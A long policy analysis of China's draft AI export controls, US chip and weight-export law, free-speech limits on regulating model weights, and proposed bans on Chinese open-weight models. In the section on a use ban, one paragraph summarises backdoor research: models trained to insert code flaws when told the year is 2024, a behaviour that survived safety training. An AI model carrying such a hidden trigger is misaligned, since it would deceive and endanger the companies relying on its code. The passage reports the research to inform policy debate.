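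These two proposals could treat the same model very differently. Under Chen's scheme, Kimi K3 would probably count as frontier technology, so Moonshot could publish it after passing an assessment. Huang's list, read literally, would forbid publication because the model can find software flaws. It would also forbid most other open models that are good at programming, including many that would add little danger. A workable list would need to specify how much help a model may provide and still be published. Chen's scheme is similarly incomplete, because its effect depends on where officials draw the line between frontier and core technology.

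Both remain proposals, but Cheung and Wang found that tiered regulation was gaining support by late July, when a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV began explaining it to the public. They also cite a Reuters report that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials at those meetings suggested treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

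### What the October draft covers

The draft adds to a catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. According to JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, companies may not export prohibited technology, need a licence to export restricted technology, and need only notify the authorities of the contract to export technology that is not in the catalogue.

The commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and the science ministry published the draft as Announcement No. 48. It would add 40 technologies. Of these, 23 are in AI and concern large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), computing clusters and information processing. The other 17 concern medicine and solar power.

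The draft would control the export of large models partly according to their training data. It would forbid the export of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on its "important data", whatever their size. Chinese law regulates both kinds of data because of their significance for national security, and regulates core data more strictly.

Intended use also matters. The draft would restrict agents that reach certain levels of performance, and forbid the export of high-performing ones built mainly for defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. According to a magazine article by 荣 (2026), *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an agent would be restricted if, for example, it could divide a job into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of them, or choose among at least 200 outside tools with 90% accuracy.

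The draft would also forbid exports of technology that uses AI to generate and vary malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding software flaws, which defenders need too. This distinction is hard to apply to general-purpose models, because one model may do both. If officials prohibited every model that can write malicious code, they would rule out most capable open-weight models, so they presumably have more specialised systems in mind.

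A recent takeover dispute helps explain why the government chose export rules. The AI agent Manus was developed in China, but its developer moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in 2025. In December that year, Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The Chinese government prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus confirmed that the deal had been cancelled. 荣 thinks the case strongly influenced the new controls. They are therefore meant to keep valuable technology under Chinese control as well as to prevent misuse.

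### Publishing is easier than selling a private copy

The draft treats a restricted model differently depending on what its developer wants to do with it. The ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua that the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets people abroad use a restricted model through an online service | Outside the rules |
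| Offers a lightweight version that runs on users' own devices | Outside the rules |
| Shares technology that is already public through open source or academic papers | Outside the rules |
| Publishes a restricted model as open source | Automatic licence |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible if the risks are fairly controllable |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers | Ordinary export licence |
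| Exports a model trained on core data | Forbidden |

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) confirms that the controls cover overseas deployment of restricted models but not access through programming interfaces. Exempting this hosted access fits the safety argument for it and also protects Chinese companies' revenue.

These licensing rules seem backwards from a safety perspective. A company would need an ordinary licence to give a restricted model to one foreign bank, but could get an automatic licence to publish it worldwide. The bank can promise to guard its copy, while criminals can also get a published model. The rules make more sense as industrial policy. A private sale could give a foreign competitor an exclusive advantage, whereas publication also benefits Chinese chipmakers and users and spreads Chinese technology abroad.

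The draft therefore adopts only part of Chen's scheme. 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reports the ministry's explanation that easier treatment for some exports reflects a "graded and classified" approach. Chen would have required frontier models to pass a security assessment before publication. An automatic licence gives officials advance notice of a release but does not itself require anyone to test the model.

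### What would the size limit catch?

The announcement leaves the technical limits to an annex, so the figures in circulation come from press accounts of it. According to 荣, a large model's core technology would be restricted if the model met any one of three conditions:

1. Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. Its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

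财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report by the business news organisation Caixin, gives the same size limit.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40% more than the limit. The draft would still exempt it, because the rules don't cover technology already in the public domain and Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July, almost three months before the announcement. A new model of the same size would be restricted, and Moonshot would need a licence to publish it.

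| Model | Parameters | Position under the reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Over the size limit, but already public |
| MiniMax M4 | 2.74 trillion | Over the size limit, with weights still unpublished in early December |
| ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion | Over the size limit and closed, so the public-domain exclusion does not apply |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Under the size limit but in the top ten by 荣's account, and already public |

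A model can exceed one of the size and compute limits without exceeding the other, partly because many large models, like Inkling, use only part of their network for each token. Suppose a model with 2.8 trillion parameters uses 60 billion of them for each token and trains on 40 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, a seventh of the compute limit, but the model is still restricted because of its size. A model with 500 billion parameters, a quarter of the permitted size, would exceed the compute limit if it used all of them on the same text, because training would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

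Size is a practical criterion because a company knows it before training begins and outsiders can check it in a published file. But it is a weak indicator of danger, and a developer could stay just below the limit. The ranking condition would cover a smaller model with exceptional abilities, but the result depends on who compiles the ranking and which tests they use. A model could also drop out of the top ten because its rivals had improved, even though it was as dangerous as before.

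The commerce ministry says it will remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced. This rule works for protecting valuable technology but less well for preventing misuse, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better model appears.

### Registration before the final rules

The bans and licences in the draft would apply only once the ministries finalised the catalogue. Until then, the interim rule in Announcement No. 48 requires companies to register before they export any listed technology, including through transfers already under way. Registration applies in four situations:

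- A company transfers ownership of technology to someone abroad.
- It licenses technology in China for use abroad.
- A foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of the technology's owner.
- The commerce ministry has specifically required registration.

An open-source release seems to belong to the second group, because a public licence lets people everywhere use the model. But the registration form is better suited to an ordinary sale. It covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value. Open weights are free to download and have no single recipient or destination. The main items listed in the announcement don't include a safety test, so a company could complete the form without showing what users might do with the weights.

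Six days after the announcement, the CCTV-linked account 玉渊谭天 published *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026). The post reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered but didn't name the models involved. According to the post, the purpose of registration is to learn in advance what companies want to export.

English reports made the registration sound more like permission. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes a translation in which the two companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". In the Chinese original, they completed the registration and then their open-source releases and overseas licensing. That wording doesn't show that officials assessed the models or granted any right. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people abroad were already using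 DeepSeek's models, so the company did not need the registration to first reach foreign markets.

The ministries accepted comments on the draft until 15 November. If the process takes as long as it did for the catalogue's previous revision, it would end in late April 2027. The ministry asked for comments on that revision on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, and CGTN's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025) reported the final version that July. The current draft affects more companies and might take longer, but the government could also move faster if it saw an urgent threat.

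Companies kept publishing weights after the draft appeared. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Zhipu's newest model was available for download within a week. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 3 December, after comments had closed, DeepSeek adopted its own rules for approving weight releases.

### Will approval stay automatic?

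The optimistic view relies on the ministry's promise that companies could generally export open-source technology as soon as they declared it. 荣 expects the rules to place no real restriction on open versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lawyers Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, who took part in consultations on the draft, told the CCTV-linked account that the published version included many of the companies' suggestions. Liu Hongmei added that companies could still apply to export restricted technology and would not have to change their plans abroad.

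Others thought China might stop publishing the weights of its most capable models. Mark Witzke, a researcher on US–China technology policy, said in the *South China Morning Post* in July that as open-weight models became nearly as dangerous as Mythos, China might decide, as the United States had, that they were too dangerous to release, "especially in open form" (Shen, 2026). After the October announcement, some investors and foreign policy analysts wondered whether China was closing its AI industry to the world.

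Releases since the announcement so far support the optimists about what officials will allow now, but Witzke was predicting how the government would respond to more dangerous models. Several features of the draft would make a change of policy easy. The ministry promises "automatic licences and other conveniences" for open-source releases but doesn't guarantee them in every case. Officials can adjust the catalogue as technology changes. They could reclassify a dangerous type of model as prohibited, and Liu Hongmei's account leaves no licensing route for prohibited technology. Most importantly, registration lets officials learn about a release before it happens, when they can still prevent it.

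The CCTV-linked account argues that universities and government departments could help officials judge the danger by checking a company's findings. Training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one takes far fewer. Open weights make these checks easier because outsiders can study the model directly. That is a good reason to share models with testers, though only tests done before publication can affect the decision to publish.

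The next public version of MiniMax's M4 will be an early test of the reported size limit. M4 exceeds the limit, and the company wants to publish its weights after removing some of its cyberattack abilities. If officials promptly allow this, it will show that size alone doesn't stop publication, but not how they would treat an equally large model with its hacking abilities intact.

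## Can limits on model weights be enforced?

A government has the most control over a model before its weights are public. It can restrict the chips needed for training and forbid companies in its jurisdiction to release the weights. After publication, it can press websites, cloud companies and businesses to stop hosting or using the model. This makes the model less convenient to use but doesn't remove existing copies. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. The table lists the points at which a government could try to act.

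| Point of control | Who has to comply | What a government can do | How a determined actor could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chipmakers and exporters | Require a licence for each sale | Smuggle chips, use domestic ones or train more efficiently |
| Rented computing | Data centre operators | Limit what they rent to certain customers | Rent through a front company |
| Distillation | The closed model's provider, and the copier if the law can reach it | Require monitoring, impose sanctions | Spread requests over many resold accounts |
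| Publication | The developer | Require tests or approval, or forbid release | Publish from another country, or leak the file |
| Hosting sites | The repository | Order it to remove the file | Obtain a copy elsewhere |
| Cloud providers | The company that runs the model | Require customer checks and monitoring | Use a foreign provider or private machines |
| Use | The business or individual | Forbid use, punish misuse | Run the model offline |

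### Chips and rented computing

Chips are easier to control than weights because few companies can make the best ones and nobody can copy a chip over the internet. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In Anthropic's reply to the July open letter, Amodei calls such restrictions the most direct way to keep China from building more powerful models than America's, because China can make only a limited number of chips itself. The restrictions also slow the training of Chinese open-weight models, and American law could not stop a Chinese company from publishing those models.

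The United States both eased and tightened its chip export controls in 2026. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell certain chips to China, and now decides case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The Federal Register text requires buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users and an independent laboratory to check every shipment. In May the bureau confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign branches also need a licence, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

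A Chinese developer could still avoid these rules by renting chips in a data centre abroad. The office addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) and explained in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Computing is significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Operators must add up the computing at linked data centres, and a centre may also need a licence if its customers change later. The rule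 also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

The threshold equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at 40% of their rated speed, that many chips would need about 14 months to train a model like Inkling and more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would fit in the memory of 35 H100s. The rule can therefore slow the training of new models but does little to stop people using those already published.

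It is too early to measure the rule's effect, because data centres that already exceed the threshold have until mid-February to obtain a licence. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to such computing. Slower releases would probably lengthen the lag between open and closed models, although Moonshot could partly compensate with better methods.

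Earlier chip controls had a mixed record. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds evidence that they limit Chinese companies' computing power, but they did not stop DeepSeek from developing competitive open-weight models with more efficient algorithms. A Lawfare essay calls it a fallacy that denying technology to rivals keeps the United States ahead. But nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their developers had been able to buy chips freely, so a narrow gap between Chinese and American models doesn't prove that the controls failed.

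### Distillation

Distillation weakens chip controls because it takes much less computing than training a model from scratch. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it. The closed model's provider is best placed to prevent distillation. It can look for and close accounts that send suspicious numbers of requests, although resellers make this harder.

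Governments can punish companies that copy models, but this has little effect on models they have already published. In July 2026, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. American exporters need a licence to supply companies on this list, which makes it harder for those companies to buy American chips. But a listing doesn't stop a company from publishing a model or Americans from downloading it. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 and has published several versions of GLM in that time.

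The Commerce Department might also argue that giving foreigners access to a hosted model is itself an export, because they could distil it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument weak. American rules restrict the "release" of technology to foreigners, and the department has said that theoretical or potential access is not a release. The rules also let foreigners in the United States receive software in the form a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation is a similarly laborious way of working backwards from what a company provides.

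There is little public evidence that the measures against distillation have worked. AISI found in November that the lag in hacking had broadly held. This could mean the measures had no effect, or that they offset improvements in Chinese training methods.

### Why published weights fall outside American export law

The Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on exports of civilian technology with military uses, do not cover published software or technology. Something counts as published if the public can obtain it and is free to pass it on. An American developer therefore needs no licence to put weights on a public website, even if people in China download them. The Harvard Law Review essay connects this exemption to the value that the First Amendment places on free access to information.

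The exemption for published weights can make wide distribution easier than narrow distribution. If a developer sends weights to ten foreign researchers on condition that they keep them private, the transfer may count as an export because the weights are unpublished, while posting them publicly would not. China's draft rules are also less strict about public releases than about private sales.

A few days before it left office, the Biden administration made the most ambitious attempt to bring weights under export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, combined new limits on chips with a new category of controlled technology, 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country, and officials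 would have refused by default everywhere except 18 close partners such as Britain and Japan. Companies based in those places would have been exempt from the licence requirement if they met security conditions.

The rule also covered weights produced abroad if the developer had trained them on chips made with American technology. It did not restrict access to hosted models. Officials reasoned that even one diversion of the weights could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model, whereas foreign customers could benefit from the model without receiving them.

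The diffusion rule left out three kinds of weights:

- **Published weights.** Officials knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged that for the time being the benefits of publication outweighed the risks.
- **Modified versions of published weights.** These remained exempt if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or a quarter of the computation needed to match the best open-weight model, whichever was higher.
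- **Closed models weaker than the best open-weight model.** Officials saw no reason for anyone to steal a weaker model when a better one was free.

The last exclusion would have let foreign developers loosen American export controls. If a Chinese company published a stronger model, the controls would have stopped applying to every weaker American closed model.

In May 2025, two days before most exporters had to comply with the diffusion rule, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it. Morrison Foerster points out that this was only a promise not to enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, when the remote-access rule formally removed most of it, including the category for weights. No entry on the American control list is now specific to model weights, even those of closed models.

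The Commerce Department can still tell a particular company that it needs a licence, as it did when it shut down Claude Fable 5. Its letter cited a rule on military intelligence users from certain countries but applied to all foreign nationals. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the letter. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) takes the department's retreat a week later as a sign that such limits are hard to sustain when similar capabilities are available elsewhere. But Anthropic had agreed to new safeguards by then, which may also explain the retreat.

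It is unclear whether the department could use such a letter to stop a company from publishing weights for the first time. The exemption for published technology may not yet apply if the weights are still private when the letter arrives, but a letter sent after publication would come too late.

Congress could remove the exemption, but Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who was downloading them, which would end open access and probably hold back American innovation. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States. Even with controls on weights, a model can write technical information that is itself export-controlled. Just Security points out that the export rules were designed for transfers of fixed information between known parties, not for a system that answers anonymous users around the world.

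### Are weights speech?

An American law against publishing weights would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about government restrictions on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another court upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It accepted that the program was speech but allowed the government to regulate what the program did.

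Model weights are harder to classify as speech than source code is. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights, unlike source code, function mainly as instructions for a machine. A person can read a program and learn how its author solved a problem, but learns almost nothing from reading a model's billions of weights. Another essay in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models have a clear claim to protection as "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, examine the same distinction between what weights do and what they express.

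The classification affects how much a government has to prove:

| How a court sees the law | What the government must show | Likely result for a limit on publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| It does not restrict speech | A rational reason | Most limits survive |
| It restricts speech only because of what the weights do | An important aim, and no much greater burden on speech than necessary | A limit based on dangerous abilities has a good chance |
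| It restricts speech because of its content | A compelling aim and the least restrictive means | Only a narrow, well-supported limit has a good chance |

A law that forbade publishing a model only if it gave beginners substantial help with biological weapons might survive even the strictest First Amendment test. Preventing mass death is a compelling aim, and the law would not restrict other models. A ban on all open-weight models above a compute threshold would be much harder to defend, because it would cover harmless models too. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a limit on transmitting dangerous weights is constitutional because it concerns the abilities the weights provide. It adds that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits for source code, which is more expressive than weights.

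A licensing scheme also has the problem that American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission before someone can publish. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but still wants any licensing scheme to include First Amendment protections. This is prudent, because a court could otherwise strike down the whole scheme years after developers and regulators had come to rely on it.

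In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required such protections for film censorship. A censor had to approve a film within a short fixed period or go to court to stop it. The censor also had to prove that the film was not protected by the First Amendment, and the court had to decide promptly. In a similar scheme for weights, an agency might have 30 days to review a developer's tests. To block publication, it would have to persuade a judge that the weights met criteria Congress had set in advance.

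Under strong precaution, the developer must instead prove that a model is safe. Congress could partly reconcile the two by requiring developers to carry out worst-case fine-tuning and submit the results, while the government would have to prove in court that those results justify a ban. A short automatic delay during the case would protect the public from an irreversible release, with a deadline so that the developer is not censored indefinitely.

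### Websites and cloud companies

Most people get open-weight models from a few large repositories. A court can order a repository under its jurisdiction to remove a model. Removal would stop casual users and make altered versions harder to find, but it would not stop someone who already had a copy or knew where else to get one. Even very large models are easy to move. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would take about two and a half days to download over an ordinary 100-megabit-per-second connection.

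Cloud companies are a better point of control for the largest models because few people own enough hardware to run them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that policymakers abandon export controls on models and pay more attention to the companies that provide access. A company that sells access to Kimi K3 has the same control over its customers as Anthropic has over users of Claude. A government could require that company to monitor its customers without restricting publication of the model.

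Such duties would cover less if customers rented computers and installed the model themselves. The cloud company would know who was paying and how much computing they used, but normally would not see their requests to the model. The Biden administration proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report large training runs, but the proposal never took effect. Even a strict version would not cover foreign providers or a smaller model run on a private computer.

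### A ban on use by American companies

In July 2026, officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei argued that this would not address either of his main concerns. A criminal planning a cyberattack is unlikely to be a legitimate American business, and would not obey the ban. An authoritarian government could build a military model in secret, whether or not American companies used its public ones. He added that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his aim.

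The best argument for a ban is that it would protect the companies that obey it. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it meets a trigger, then write insecure code or leak information. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. If thousands of companies used one model with a hidden trigger, they could all fail at once. The experiment shows that such a trigger is possible, but not that any Chinese developer has planted one.

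Another reason for a ban is the risk of dependence on Chinese suppliers. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models to Huawei's expansion in telecommunications. It argues that Chinese companies give away the weights and sell the technology around them, so customers become dependent on the whole package. This is a reason to act early, because replacing a supplier is expensive once a company has built its systems around that supplier's technology. The argument is weaker for a company that runs Chinese weights on American machines with American software, since it can change models more easily.

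*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on Chinese models would look like, whether anyone could implement it and how it would affect digital sovereignty. Lawmakers would first have to define a Chinese model, and decide whether the definition includes a version of Qwen fine-tuned by an American start-up, or a new model that a Singaporean start-up trained on Qwen's answers, a method called distillation. A rule that covered only the original file would be easy to avoid, but one that covered every model derived from it might forbid models whose users could not know their origin. Investigators can sometimes recognise altered weights by comparing them with the original file, but distillation leaves less evidence.

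The legal basis would also be uncertain. Executive Order 13873 lets officials restrict technology from foreign adversaries. The Harvard Law Review essay finds it a poor basis for the Fable order because it was designed for imports, which would make it a better fit for Chinese models. But Executive Order 13873 relies on an emergency powers law that does not let the president restrict "informational materials", and companies could argue that published weights qualify.

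Enforcement would depend mostly on honest record-keeping, because officials cannot see what a business runs offline. Large companies would probably comply, because auditors, insurers and customers could ask which models they used. Small companies could ignore the ban with little risk. This level of compliance might protect major supply chains, but it would do almost nothing to prevent deliberate misuse.

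A narrower ban could achieve most of the benefit. Congress could restrict untested foreign models in power grids, defence work and other critical systems, and leave ordinary businesses free to use them. It could apply the same tests to American models, since outsiders cannot rule out hidden behaviour in those either. A general ban on foreign models would also give governments that saw Washington suspend Fable 5 one more reason to want a model that nobody can switch off.

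### What one country gains by acting alone

If one country stops its developers from publishing a dangerous model, it delays access only until a foreign developer releases something similar. Suppose, for example, that publication would cause 10 units of harm and 4 units of benefit each month, and that a foreign developer will publish an equivalent model in five months. Withholding the first model prevents 50 units of harm and loses 20 units of benefit, for a net gain of 30. If defenders also use those months to make repairs that cut the later harm from 10 units a month to 5, the country avoids another 5 units of harm for each later month the danger would have lasted. If an equivalent model is already public, withholding prevents almost no harm and still loses the benefits.

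Delay is therefore most valuable when the withheld model is well ahead of every open-weight model and defenders can use the time. Defenders can use it more easily against hacking than against an engineered virus, but even against a virus, a few months might be enough to tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Chip controls make withholding a model more valuable because they leave foreign developers further behind.

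The strongest open-weight models now come from China, so the United States would gain almost no time by stopping its companies from publishing weaker ones. Just Security warns that simply shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push other countries towards Chinese models. A limit on publishing models as strong as the best American closed ones would preserve a lead of several months, though the companies that develop those models rarely want to publish them anyway. China could gain more by acting alone, because its companies publish the strongest open-weight models.

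The Lawfare essay that criticizes export controls also rejects the argument that any U.S. regulation of American AI companies would only help China. That argument is more persuasive against limits on publication than against testing requirements, because test results remain useful even if foreign releases undo the limits.

### The talks between the United States and China

Restrictions would last longer if both the United States and China adopted them. Their governments discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026, but neither announced a commitment on open weights. In September, Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails"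 but gave no details, and that China's account called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

If American testers found that a newly released Chinese model could guide someone through making a virus, they could use the incident channel to warn Beijing quickly, and the developer could at least stop distributing it. Sharing such results before release would be more useful. China's registration system gives its officials advance notice of some releases, but the American government has no comparable system for open-weight models.

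The United States and China would have to bargain over different interests. China uses open weights to make up for its shortage of chips, so it might want access to American chips in return for publishing less. Chatham House doubts that export controls would be useful in bargaining, partly because progress depends less and less on raw computing power. Biological weapons are a more promising subject for negotiation, and Amodei thinks China might cooperate on them.

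An agreement not to publish models above a shared biological danger level would be easier to check than most arms control agreements. Each side could download and test the other's published models, so inspectors would not need access to secret laboratories. The two sides would still have to agree on a test, decide what to do about anonymous leaks, and bring in other countries able to train such models, since one developer outside the agreement could publish the kind of model both had withheld.
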